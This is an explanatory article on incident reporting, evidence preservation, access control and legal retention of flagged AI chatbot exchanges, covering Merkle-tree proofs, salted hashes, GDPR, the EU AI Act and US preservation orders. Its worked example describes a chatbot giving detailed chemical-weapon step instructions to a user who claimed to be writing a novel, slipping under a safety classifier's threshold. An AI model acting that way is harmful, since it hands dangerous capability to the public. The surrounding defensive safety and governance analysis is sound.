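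British law also makes it an offence to possess an item containing advice or guidance about sexually abusing children, so a chatbot's answer can be illegal to keep even if the conversation has no images. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explained that the government had widened the testing power to cover extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and advice on grooming. A provider operating in the UK therefore needs its lawyers to review its text logs as well as its images.

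### Separating dangerous detail from the account of an incident

An American company can generally hold weapon instructions legally. In the UK, it is an offence to possess a document likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse, which a safety team would presumably have. The greater danger is that the instructions will reach someone who can use them, which becomes more likely as more people read them.

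The usual safeguard is need-to-know access, which lets people see harmful details only if their task requires it, regardless of seniority. A chemist judging whether a model's answer would work must read it. An engineer adjusting a threshold may need only the scores. An executive deciding whether to withdraw a model needs the chemist's judgement but not the answer itself.

Computer security teams have for years limited how they share dangerous details. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program normally tells the maker privately and publishes later, once users can protect themselves. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, gives makers 90 days to release a fix. If they meet the deadline, the team generally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the fix. Entries in CVE, the public catalogue of flaws, identify the affected product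 and the type of weakness but don't have to include a working attack. Security teams also label the documents they share to show who may see them. Under the Traffic Light Protocol, red means that only the people in the conversation may have the information.

A flagged exchange can contain both a jailbreak, meaning the wording that got past the safeguards, and a harmful answer. The jailbreak becomes much less useful once the company has fixed the weakness, although it may still work on other companies' models. A correct recipe for a weapon stays dangerous because the chemistry doesn't change. A company might therefore publish the jailbreak after a few months but never publish the answer.

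Biologists have tried to publish findings without the dangerous details. In 2013, researchers at California's public health department described what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin. They withheld its genetic sequence, which others could have used to make the toxin, because they knew of no antitoxin for it. Later tests showed that an existing antitoxin worked.

Limiting harmful content to people who need it can be hard. In 2011, a US advisory board asked two teams to leave key methods out of papers about making H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals. Officials hoped to give the full methods to scientists with a legitimate need, but they could not quickly agree on who qualified or how to control access. The board reversed its position after seeing revised papers, and both appeared in full in 2012. An AI company has an easier task because it can name its few authorised readers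 in advance. It should do so before an incident, when nobody is pressing for a copy.

### Writing up one exchange

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to do one step in making a toxic chemical, claiming it is for a novel. The model answers in detail and the classifier misses the exchange, but a later check of the account's activity flags it. The safety team then has to write an incident report for forty people, most of whom will never work on the case.

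The quickest draft would paste in the exchange and so put usable instructions in forty inboxes. A safer version might read:

> On 3 March, a user asked for help with one step in producing a toxic chemical and presented the request as research for a novel. The model gave a detailed answer. Output classifier version 12 scored the answer 0.46 against a threshold of 0.50, so the system let it through. An account-level check flagged the user nine hours later. A chemist on the safety team judged that the answer would help someone with basic laboratory training. The company suspended the account and is checking whether the model gave other users similar answers. Record 4471 contains the full exchange, and the chemical safety lead decides who may open it.

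The report leaves out the chemical's name, the step, the quantities and the exact wording of the prompt. It keeps the fictional framing because engineers need to know which weakness to test and the trick is already widely known. The scores show that the classifier nearly caught the answer, and the nine hours show how long the user could have gone on asking.

The chemist's judgement that the answer would work is sensitive because it would help someone who already had the answer. Whether a method will work is often the hardest thing for an amateur to establish. The judgement is safe in this report because readers cannot tell which answer it refers to. But if a later report names the chemical, anyone with both reports can match the judgement to the answer. Whoever approves a report should read it alongside the earlier ones.

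A good check is to give the draft to an expert who has not seen the exchange and ask what they can work out. If the expert can guess the chemical, the author needs to cut more. But an author can also cut so much that nobody can act on the report. Under the privacy system that OpenAI announced in August 2026, the company's staff see only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to share more. That may be enough to decide whether to contact a customer, but an engineer could not use it to work out why the classifier failed.

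The summary can replace the exchange in the inboxes, but the exchange itself has to stay in the store so that someone who doubts the answer was "detailed" can check.

### Violent, hateful and self-harm content

An American company can lawfully keep most violent stories, racist abuse and conversations about suicide. Some countries have stricter laws. In the UK, for example, possessing extreme pornography is a crime. Even where keeping such records is legal, a company has good reasons to limit who sees them.

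Many of these records reveal more about a person than about a technique. A conversation about suicide may reveal a diagnosis, a workplace or a family quarrel. A British TikTok user who complained to the company also described past abuse. Staff handling her complaint posted her photo, internet address and device details in Lark, according to an extract in beSpacific from the New York Times investigation. Because people identify themselves in what they write, someone has to edit the text of a copy as well as delete the account name.

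Other content does harm when people see it. The gunman who attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 livestreamed the killings to reach an audience, and Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours. Technology companies now share hashes of terrorist videos, much as they do for abuse images. Content about suicide can lead to imitation, so the World Health Organization advises journalists not to describe the method. The same advice suits an incident report, since one sent to forty colleagues may well reach someone at risk.

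Hateful content should be written up differently from the chemical case, because whether the user broke a rule often depends on the exact words. "The user insulted a religious group" could describe a crude joke or a call to attack a place of worship. The writer of a report should quote the few words that determined the decision, masking slurs if they prefer, and leave the rest in the store.

A reviewer who believes a user is about to attempt suicide needs the conversation and any contact details immediately, whereas a chemist can wait a day for permission to open a recipe. Engineers who study the same conversation to improve a classifier need its wording but not the user's identity. The company can keep one record for both uses if it gives the reviewer emergency access, which it checks afterwards, and shows the engineers a version with identifying details removed.

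## Secure storage, proof of integrity and control of access

A stored exchange can settle a dispute over a summary only if nobody could have altered it since it was stored. Sometimes people may suspect the company itself of tampering. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, OpenAI is the defendant and also holds the chat logs that the families want to use against it. Police forensic units have developed a routine for answering similar doubts, because a defendant can always suggest that an officer changed a file.

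Several guides set out this routine. ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012) is the international standard. Guttman, White and Walraven (2022) advise American police evidence rooms in *Digital Evidence Preservation*. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), is for people who collect online evidence of war crimes and other abuses. The guides' main steps fit an exchange with an AI model fairly well.

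| Step | With a seized phone | With a flagged exchange |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capture | An examiner copies everything on the phone, including deleted files | The provider's system saves the exact input and output |
| Hash | The examiner hashes the copy and keeps the hash elsewhere | The system hashes the record within seconds and sends the hash to a separate log |
| Sealed master copy | Nobody edits the first copy | The store encrypts the record and opens it only to settle a dispute |
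| Working copy | Analysts search a duplicate | Reviewers read a duplicate, with personal details removed where possible |
| Custody log | Everyone who handles the evidence signs for it | The store adds an entry whenever someone opens, copies or exports the record |
| Disposal | Police wipe the copies | The company destroys the record's encryption key and logs the date and reason |

### Capturing and hashing the exchange

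A hash shows only that a record has not changed since someone computed the hash. Guttman and colleagues list ways to defeat this check. Someone can alter the evidence before the first hash, or alter it later, hash it again and overwrite the old value. With the outdated hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, a forger can prepare two versions that share a hash. Guttman and colleagues advise hashing as close to collection as possible and storing the hash where people with access to the evidence cannot change it. At an AI company those people are its own staff, so someone outside the company should hold a copy of the hash.

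It is harder to hash a record early when the flag comes late. In the previous section's example, the system flagged record 4471 nine hours after the conversation. If a company hashed records only when it flagged them, this one would have been unprotected for those nine hours. The company could instead hash every exchange as the answer leaves the model. A SHA-256 hash, the current standard type, takes up 32 bytes, so the hypothetical provider with 2 million exchanges a day would add only 64 megabytes of hashes daily.

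The system should save the text in its original form. OHCHR recommends this for web pages and asks investigators to document any conversion. A screenshot of a chat would miss instructions that an attacker had hidden in invisible characters. OHCHR also tells investigators to synchronise their clocks. A wrong clock could make a question about a shotgun appear to come after the shooting instead of before it.

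A model's answer depends on much that the user never sees, whereas a photograph is more or less complete as a file. Besides the tool results and classifier details that investigators need, the record should therefore give the exact model version, because companies often update a model without changing its public name. It should also include the system prompt, which is the instructions a developer sends to the model before the user's message, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word.

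Thousands of exchanges may share one system prompt. The company can store each version of the prompt once and put its hash in the records, provided it keeps that version for as long as any record refers to it.

Hashing each turn of the conversation separately also helps. Guttman and colleagues suggest hashing a large file in blocks, so that damage to one block casts doubt on only that part. Separate hashes would also let a company hand over some turns and prove them genuine while withholding others. The California judge's order in the Tumbler Ridge cases, which treats the conversations about weapons separately, calls for something similar.

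### Why a rerun cannot replace the stored answer

Language models, as companies normally run them, are neither repeatable (giving the same result in the same test environment) nor reproducible (giving the same result in a different one), as ISO/IEC define those terms. A company that keeps the prompt but deletes the dangerous answer therefore can't rely on running the prompt again if anyone asks for the answer.

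Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes a test with an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers sent it the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They set the temperature to zero, so the model always picked the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). They got 80 different answers, although in theory all should have been the same, and the most common answer appeared only 78 times. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

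Rounding can lead a model to answer identical requests differently. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects how the software splits up its sums. Two identical requests can therefore produce slightly different numbers because one arrived when the server was busier. When two words are almost equally likely, that difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that word. On a borderline request, it could conceivably decide whether the model refuses.

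Thinking Machines Lab also solved the problem by using routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, which made all 1,000 answers identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with these routines instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34%. It also describes a way to fix the random choices so that answers repeat even at higher temperatures.

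A provider that adopted these methods would still have to keep every old model and suitable hardware working. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the graphics chips can significantly change a model's answers. The provider would also slow all its traffic by about a third to avoid storing the answers to perhaps 0.05% of it. Anyone who obtained a stored prompt and the old model could still regenerate the dangerous answer. Storing the answer is cheaper and gives better evidence, because a rerun shows only what the model produces now.

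### Master copies, working copies and the custody log

Reviewers who translate, annotate or redact text can damage it if they work on the only copy. OHCHR therefore advises investigators to work only on duplicates and, if possible, to store them in a separate system from the original. A company can give each working copy the original's record number and a hash of its own. If a reviewer and a banned user later disagree about a sentence, someone can compare the working copy with the original.

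The custody log for record 4471 might show that the system sealed the master on 3 March, the chemist opened a working copy the next morning, and an engineer exported the scores that afternoon. Each entry should give the person, time, action and reason. It should identify the record by number and leave out the text, so that the recipe cannot leak through the log. The log should also name any software used to search the records. NIST's *Digital Investigation Techniques* (2022) warns that two examiners may find different parts of the relevant evidence because there are often several ways to search for it.

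Hashes sometimes fail to match because of accidental damage, such as a decaying disk. ISO/IEC use "spoliation" for any change that reduces the value of evidence, and "tampering" only for deliberate changes. A good custody log helps to distinguish accidental changes from deliberate ones, and a backup lets the company replace the damaged file. OHCHR suggests regularly checking the hashes of random samples, and relays technology experts' advice to keep at least three copies, on two types of storage, with one copy in a different location. War crimes investigators mainly fear losing their evidence, but a company that holds weapon instructions also has to worry about theft, so it may reasonably settle for two encrypted copies.

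### Proving that nobody has changed the store

Keeping an outside copy of every hash would be cumbersome. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, avoids this by combining the hashes of a whole store into a single number.

Suppose a store has four records, A to D. SHA-256 would turn each into a number of up to 78 digits. We will use 17, 42, 68 and 35 as the four hashes instead, to keep the arithmetic short. In this example, we combine two hashes by multiplying the left one by 3, adding the right one and keeping the last two digits.

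```
             18
           /    \
         93      39
        /  \    /  \
      17   42  68   35
      A    B   C    D
```

A and B combine to give 93, since 3 × 17 + 42 = 93. C and D give 239, which is cut to its last two digits, 39. Combining 93 and 39 gives 318, which becomes 18. This top number is the root, and it depends on all four records. If someone edits C so that its hash becomes 12, the number above C and D changes to 71 and the root changes to 50, so anyone who recorded the original root can detect the edit.

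A forger could easily get around this rule by changing D as well, so that the root is 18 again, but nobody knows how to do that with SHA-256.

The tree also lets the company prove that one record belongs to the store without revealing the text of the others. Suppose the company gives an auditor the text of C and the numbers 35 and 93. The auditor hashes C to get 68, combines it with 35 to get 39, and combines 93 with 39 to get 18. If 18 matches the root that the auditor already holds, C was in the store when the company computed the root, and nobody has changed it since.

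Each doubling of the store adds one more level to the tree, so a proof for a store of *n* records takes at most log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up. At 1,000 flagged records a day, the hypothetical provider would have 730,000 after two years. That is fewer than 2²⁰ (1,048,576), so a proof takes at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. For a thirty-day log of all traffic, which would hold 60 million exchanges, a proof would take at most 26 hashes.

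Web browsers already rely on this method. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, use it for public logs of the certificates that websites present to prove their identity. Their definition also works when the number of records is not a power of two. Writing *H* for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings together:

- for a single record *d*, root(*d*) = *H*(0 ‖ *d*)
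- for *n* records, root(*d*₁ … *d*ₙ) = *H*(1 ‖ root(*d*₁ … *d*ₖ) ‖ root(*d*ₖ₊₁ … *d*ₙ)), where *k* is the largest power of two smaller than *n*.

The 0 and 1 prevent a forger from passing off a pair of hashes as a record.

As the store grows, an auditor also needs to know that each new version still contains the old records. Suppose three more records arrive and their part of the tree combines to 60. The new root is 3 × 18 + 60 = 114, which becomes 14. An auditor who holds the old root, 18, needs only the number 60 to check that the old root leads to 14. If it does, the first four records must still be there, unchanged and in the same order.

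For this to work, outsiders have to hold the roots. If the company keeps the only copy, it can edit a record, rebuild the tree and present the new root as the original. Laurie and colleagues also warn that a dishonest operator could show different versions of the log to different people. The company could send its root every hour to, say, a regulator and an auditor, who would compare what they received. A blockchain, a database that many parties hold jointly, would serve the same purpose, but Guttman and colleagues think running one is too much work for most evidence units.

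Even a perfect tree cannot show that the company left a record out. Website certificate logs address this by issuing a signed receipt for each certificate they accept. If the log later fails to prove that it contains the certificate, the receipt is evidence against it. An AI company could send a similar receipt with every ban notice, so that it could not lose the exchange behind a disputed ban unnoticed. This would not help if the company had missed an exchange like record 4471 altogether, because nobody would have a receipt for it.

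### Guessing a prompt from its hash

Someone with the SHA-256 hash of a short prompt may be able to find the text by hashing likely prompts until one matches, even though nobody can work backwards from the hash itself. Companies recognise known abuse images in much the same way, and the method works just as well on known sentences. A single graphics card can compute billions of hashes a second, so it can try a billion likely prompts in about a second.

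In the proofs above, the auditor who checked record C received the hash of D. If D is the prompt "how do I make a pipe bomb", the auditor could discover this by hashing likely prompts and comparing the results with D's hash. A full answer of several hundred words is much harder to guess, but hashing each turn separately leaves short prompts exposed.

One solution is a salt, a long random number that the system adds to the text before hashing it. A 128-bit salt gives each prompt about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible hashes. Someone who guessed the right prompt would still need about 10²¹ years to try every salt at ten billion a second. Websites often store a password's salt beside its hash, which still stops a thief from attacking all the passwords at once. But the salt for a flagged prompt must stay secret, because anyone who has it can test guesses at the prompt against the hash.

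A keyed hash mixes in one secret key for the whole store. This is simpler to manage than a separate salt for each record, and the same prompt always gives the same hash, so the company can count how often a prompt was sent without having to read it. But if the key leaks, every short prompt in the store becomes guessable. Separate salts limit the damage, and the company can destroy one salt without affecting the other records.

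According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain*, the European Data Protection Board's guidance on blockchains considers a plain hash generally too weak to keep personal data confidential on a public blockchain. The board treats even a salted hash as personal data. A company's own log is less exposed than a public blockchain, but the data behind a hash is just as easy to guess.

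### Deleting a record by destroying its key

Destroying a record's encryption key deletes the master copy as well as any backups encrypted with it. NIST's draft *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) calls this cryptographic erase. According to the draft, it usually takes a fraction of a second and may be the only thorough method for cloud storage, where customers can't reach the physical disks.

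Deleting a record by destroying its encryption key works only if the company encrypted the text before storing it and destroys every copy of the key. A search index containing the record's words would survive, as would a key in an old backup. The company still has to back up its keys, because losing one by accident would destroy evidence. No one can confirm the deletion by inspecting the disk, since the encrypted data remains there, so the company has to show that it handled the keys properly. NIST provides a sample certificate for recording how and when an organisation erased something. The final version of its guidance, released in September 2025 (NIST, 2025), adds advice on when keys managed outside the storage device may be acceptable.

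A company can limit the number of keys it has to guard by grouping records that expire on the same day. The system encrypts each record's key with a key for that day, and keeps the daily keys in two secure hardware devices that never export them. For a two-year store, the company would guard about 730 daily keys instead of 730,000 record keys. On the expiry date, the company erases that day's key from both devices. If a court has ordered it to keep one of the records, it first has to re-encrypt that record's key with a different key. Deleting a single record early, for instance after a successful appeal, is harder because its key may survive in backups until the daily key expires.

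A thief who copied the encrypted records before the deletion still has them. The thief cannot read them without the key, but could if someone later breaks the encryption.

When the company deletes C, it should keep C's hash in the tree, because D's proof depends on it. Since entries stay in the log after the records are deleted, the log should contain only hashes, never text. EDPB (2026) warns that blockchains have no default process for deleting entries, and any log that outsiders can check has a similar problem. A company can work around this by starting a new tree each month and discarding the old one once all its records have expired.

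If the company keeps the salt after deleting a record's text, it can use the remaining hash to confirm that someone else's copy is genuine. Without the salt, the hash shows only that a record existed by a certain time. Suppose a banned user appeals after the company has deleted the text, and produces a saved copy of the conversation. The company can hash each turn with its salt and compare the result with the logged hash to check whether the user edited the copy. The match must be exact, so this won't work if the copy has lost even a line break.

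If the company keeps the salt, however, it can test guesses about what the user wrote. It could instead send the salt to the user with the ban notice and delete its own copy. Only the user could then prove what the conversation contained, but many people would lose the salt before they needed it.

### Who can open the store

Hashes reveal changes to a record but do not stop people from reading it. To prevent that, companies rely mainly on limiting who can open the store, when and from where.

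At Anthropic, only a small set of approved reviewers can open retained conversations from business customers, and they must do so through a controlled route. The company says reviewers cannot suppress or modify the log of their access. Eligible organisations can receive their own access logs and add customer-managed encryption keys.

Microsoft requires its reviewers to use Secure Access Workstations, which are locked-down computers reserved for sensitive work. An infected email attachment opened on a reviewer's ordinary laptop is therefore less likely to expose the store. Reviewers also need "just-in-time" approval from a manager. In such systems, people have no standing access and get it only when they need it, usually for a limited period. A password stolen while a reviewer has no approved access therefore does not open the store. For customers whose service runs in the European Economic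 Area, the reviewers must also be located there.

For the most dangerous records, such as a recipe for a nerve agent, a company could split the key into parts so that no employee can use it alone, as Guttman and colleagues suggest for seized cryptocurrency. Two people would then have to agree before anyone opened the record. Waiting for two people would be too slow for a suicide threat, where a reviewer may have minutes.

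These measures work best against outsiders and casual curiosity. An approved reviewer with a valid reason to open a record can still describe it to someone else from memory, and the log will show only that the reviewer opened it. A manager who approves dozens of requests a day may also stop reading them.

An access log helps only if someone examines it. US prosecutors say that in 2015 a Twitter engineer, Ali Alzabarah, looked up the data of more than 6,000 users while working for Saudi Arabia. Access on that scale should stand out in any log, but a reviewer who opens one extra record a week, perhaps a former partner's, looks much like a busy colleague. Software can pick out entries with no case number, and a second person can check a random sample and ask why the reviewer needed each record.

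Some people and programs can also reach the retained data without using the official route. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, automated safety systems assess this data by default, so software processes conversations that employees cannot read. An engineer who can change that software may be able to copy its input. Anthropic's promise about the log covers reviewers, but the administrators who run the log may have wider powers. Sending the log's root hashes to outsiders would expose any later edit, including one made by an administrator.

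An intruder who gets into the database another way leaves no entry in the reviewers' log. Guttman and colleagues call encryption of stored data the strongest protection against such breaches. In the McKinsey breach, where the messages were in plain text, encryption would have helped only if the hacking agent could not reach the keys. The system that decrypts records for reviewers must be able to use those keys, which makes it the obvious target.

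## What the law orders kept and what it orders deleted

A company cannot freely choose when to seal, hash or destroy its records. European privacy law generally pushes it to delete a flagged chat, but a court, the police or a safety regulator may require it to keep some of the same text.

### One flagged chat under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies anywhere in the world that offer services to people in the EU. Suppose a man in Lyon asks an American company's chatbot to write text messages that look as if they come from a bank. He pastes in the names and phone numbers of the forty people he wants to text. He also mentions that he lost his job after a diagnosis of depression and that he has a fraud conviction. A classifier flags the chat, a reviewer confirms the flag, and the company bans him.

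Article 5 allows the company to keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation), and only for as long as it needs them (storage limitation). The article sets no number of days, so the company has to choose a period that suits each purpose and be able to defend it. For appeals, the EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain about a ban, which is a sensible benchmark even for chatbots that the Act may not cover. The company may need longer to spot a second account, but for that it needs only the man's identifying details and none of the text. Once the company has decided whether to warn the forty people on his list, it has little reason to keep their names.

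Minimisation is hard to reconcile with the sealed master copy that forensic guides recommend. An investigator wants the whole original conversation, but the diagnosis has nothing to do with the fraud. If the company hashes each turn separately, it can delete only the turn that mentions depression and still verify the rest. If the man mentioned it in the same message as his request, the company has to either keep the diagnosis or alter the record.

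Every use of personal data also needs a legal basis under Article 6. For safety monitoring, companies usually rely on "legitimate interests", which they have to justify in three steps. First, the interest must be real and lawful, and the GDPR's preamble gives fraud prevention as an example. Second, keeping the data must be necessary, so the company fails this step if a score or a hashed phone number would be enough. Third, the man's interests must not outweigh the company's. He can reasonably expect a company to keep evidence of an attempted fraud. A novelist whose crime scene set off the classifier has a stronger case for deletion, and people whose chats nobody flagged have an even stronger one. The test therefore supports keeping a small store of flagged records, but a long-lived log of all traffic is hard to justify.

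### Sensitive details and criminal offences

A company cannot rely on legitimate interests alone to keep data about the man's depression. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from processing data about health, sex life, religion, political opinions and a few other matters unless an exception applies, and legitimate interest is not an exception. The exceptions include explicit consent, legal claims and a substantial public interest recognised in EU or national law. In 2023, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data as one inseparable set, the prohibition covers the entire set. On a strict reading, a single mention of depression could make it unlawful to store the whole chat.

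In an earlier ruling, from 2019, the same court was more lenient with search engines, which also take in sensitive data they never asked for. It ruled that they have to apply the prohibition only when someone asks them to remove a link. A chatbot company could argue for similar treatment, but its argument is weaker because it stores private messages, whereas a search engine links to pages that other people have published. Some of the company's classifiers are also designed specifically to detect signs of suicide or sexual content. The cautious course is to strip sensitive details from every working copy and keep the master copy only while a legal claim is a realistic prospect.

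Article 10 allows a company to process data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorises it. The man's conviction clearly falls under this rule. It is less clear whether the company's own label, "fraud", does, because it records a suspicion. The 2019 ruling extended Article 10 to information about investigations and trials that ended without a conviction, but it did not deal with a private company's suspicions. British law, which kept most of the GDPR after Brexit, expressly includes alleged offences. It also lets organisations process such data to prevent or detect unlawful acts, on certain conditions, so a provider may have a clearer legal basis in Britain than in France.

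### When the user asks for deletion

Article 17 gives the man a right to have the chat erased on several grounds, including that the company no longer needs it or never had a lawful basis for keeping it. The company normally has one month to answer his request, and can take two more if the case is complex. It may refuse to the extent that it needs the chat for "the establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims".

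If the man is contesting his ban, or one of the forty people is suing, the exception clearly applies. The company might argue that it also applies because he could sue at any time in the next five years, France's usual limit for civil claims. But if the exception covered every possible lawsuit, little of the right would remain, since almost anyone might sue a company they have dealt with. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, accepts a compromise it calls intermediate archiving, in which an organisation moves old files out of daily use and keeps them in a restricted store until the relevant claims expire.

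Some banned users need their data kept. Article 18 lets people require a company to keep data it no longer needs if they need the data for their own legal claim. A banned user could use this right to stop a thirty-day deletion, but only if they knew about it and wrote to the company in time.

A company that breaks these rules by keeping too much data can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

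### Logs and incidents under the EU AI Act

The logging rules in the EU AI Act of 2024 apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan, so many chats fall outside them. Article 12 requires developers to build these systems so that they log events automatically. Article 19 requires the developer to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 puts the same duty on the organisation that uses the system. Both periods apply unless data protection law provides otherwise.

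A general chatbot does not become high-risk merely because people can ask it dangerous questions, so the logging rules would not cover the man in Lyon. They could apply if a bank had built a loan assessor on the same model and he had tried to trick it into approving him. But Article 12 requires only a log of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, and does not specify that the log must include the full prompt and answer. The bank might log only that the assessor refused a request at 14:05 and which rule it applied. That could arguably satisfy the Act, but an investigator would learn very little from it.

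These duties have not started yet. The EU originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, then amended the Act this year. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. The EU delayed them partly because European standards bodies had twice missed deadlines for the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time.

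Article 73 applies after a serious incident, such as a death or major disruption to critical infrastructure. The developer of a high-risk system must report the incident within 15 days, or within 10 days for a death and two for critical infrastructure. It must also investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who wants to retrain a faulty model to see whether the problem goes away would have to wait until the authorities have been told. The article does not require their permission, and it does not clearly cover an urgent fix that isn't part of an investigation. It also doesn't mention logs, although deleting them could obstruct an evaluation just as badly. Since the article covers only high-risk systems, it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

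Since August 2025, Article 55 of the Act has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots, to document serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, and asks companies to keep their documentation of an incident for at least five years. Companies that follow the code still cannot presume that they comply with the Act. The European Parliament points out that only harmonised standards provide that presumption, and the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

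The code calls for a description, not a transcript, of the outputs that led to the incident and the inputs behind them, but a company can hardly describe an answer it has deleted. If an incident came eight months after the flag, as at Tumbler Ridge, a company with a thirty-day deletion rule might have only its reviewers' notes left.

### Reports to California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets the ordinary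 deadline at 72 hours.

California's definition is narrow. It covers, for example, a death or injury that results from the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from a developer losing control of the model. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people, and no developer had lost control of a model, so SB 53 would not have required a report even if it had applied in British Columbia.

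Where SB 53 applies, it requires a report of the incident but not the underlying text. The developer must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, and describe it in a short, plain statement. These requirements don't stop the company from deleting the chats afterwards. A company that redacts the safety documents it has to publish must keep the unredacted versions for five years. The legislators evidently saw the value of keeping the original behind a public summary, but they applied the idea only to company policies. The federal rules on reporting child abuse images go further and require the provider to preserve the contents of the report for a year.

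### Preservation requests from investigators

American investigators can ask a company to save existing records before they have the legal authority to read them. Under section 2703(f) of title 18 of the US Code, a provider that gets such a request from a government agency must preserve the records "in its possession" for 90 days, and the agency can extend this by another 90 days. The section is part of the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which covers providers of electronic communication and of remote storage or processing. A chatbot company probably counts as one or the other, but courts have rarely had to decide.

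Investigators can make the request without a judge's approval, and the statute does not require anyone to tell the user. The request does not entitle investigators to see the text, for which they normally need a warrant. It also does not determine when a company may voluntarily give the text to the police.

A request helps only if it arrives before the company deletes the chat. If the FBI writes on the twenty-ninth day of a thirty-day retention period, the company has to save a copy that its deletion system won't erase. The request does not require the company to record what the user types afterward, and under zero data retention there may be nothing to copy.

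The law professor Orin Kerr has argued that copying someone's account in this way is a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures. He argues that the government should therefore need a good reason to do it. A federal appeals court disagreed in *United States v. Rosenow* (2022) that such copying is a seizure, partly because the user could still use his account as before. That reasoning is less convincing when the user has tried to delete a chat, because the company's copy then defeats the user's choice.

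### Legal holds

In the US, a company must place a legal hold on relevant records, meaning it stops deleting them, as soon as it reasonably expects a lawsuit, even if nobody has sent it a letter. OpenAI had little reason to expect a lawsuit when it banned the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, but it had clear reason to on the day of the shooting. A company that deletes records on a fixed schedule before it expects any dispute has usually done nothing wrong, so it has good reason to write the schedule down and follow it.

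Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a company loses electronic records that it should have kept because it failed to take reasonable steps, and nobody can restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to repair the harm. The judge may tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable, or decide the case against the company outright, only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

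A legal hold covers records that may matter to the dispute and usually leaves everything else on its normal deletion schedule. But a hold can be much broader, as in the copyright litigation against OpenAI.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build ChatGPT. OpenAI says this is fair use under American copyright law. Other news outlets and book authors have brought similar claims, which a federal court in Manhattan is handling together. Users' chats matter to the litigation because they can show how often ChatGPT gives users the text of an article.

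In January 2025 the court heard that OpenAI was deleting some of this evidence. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make the company keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. Four months later OpenAI had still not said whether it would. On 13 May Wang ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *Order*). Three days later she declined to reconsider, but left OpenAI free to ask again.

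The order affected most of OpenAI's customers. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), it covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and business customers who used the API without ZDR. ZDR customers were not affected because OpenAI had no stored text to preserve. At a hearing on 27 May, Wang confirmed that ChatGPT Enterprise was also exempt. Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reported that she tried to reassure users by saying the order was "not forever".

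The plaintiffs' best argument was that the surviving chats could be a biased sample. Suppose one in 1,000 kept chats reproduces a news article, but five in 1,000 deleted chats do. If people delete a tenth of their chats, the true rate is 1.4 in 1,000, and a sample of the surviving chats would understate it by more than a quarter. Nobody had shown that deleted chats differed in this way. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order on 26 June because it was a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats to hide infringement. Many more users presumably delete chats because the chats are embarrassing or no longer needed.

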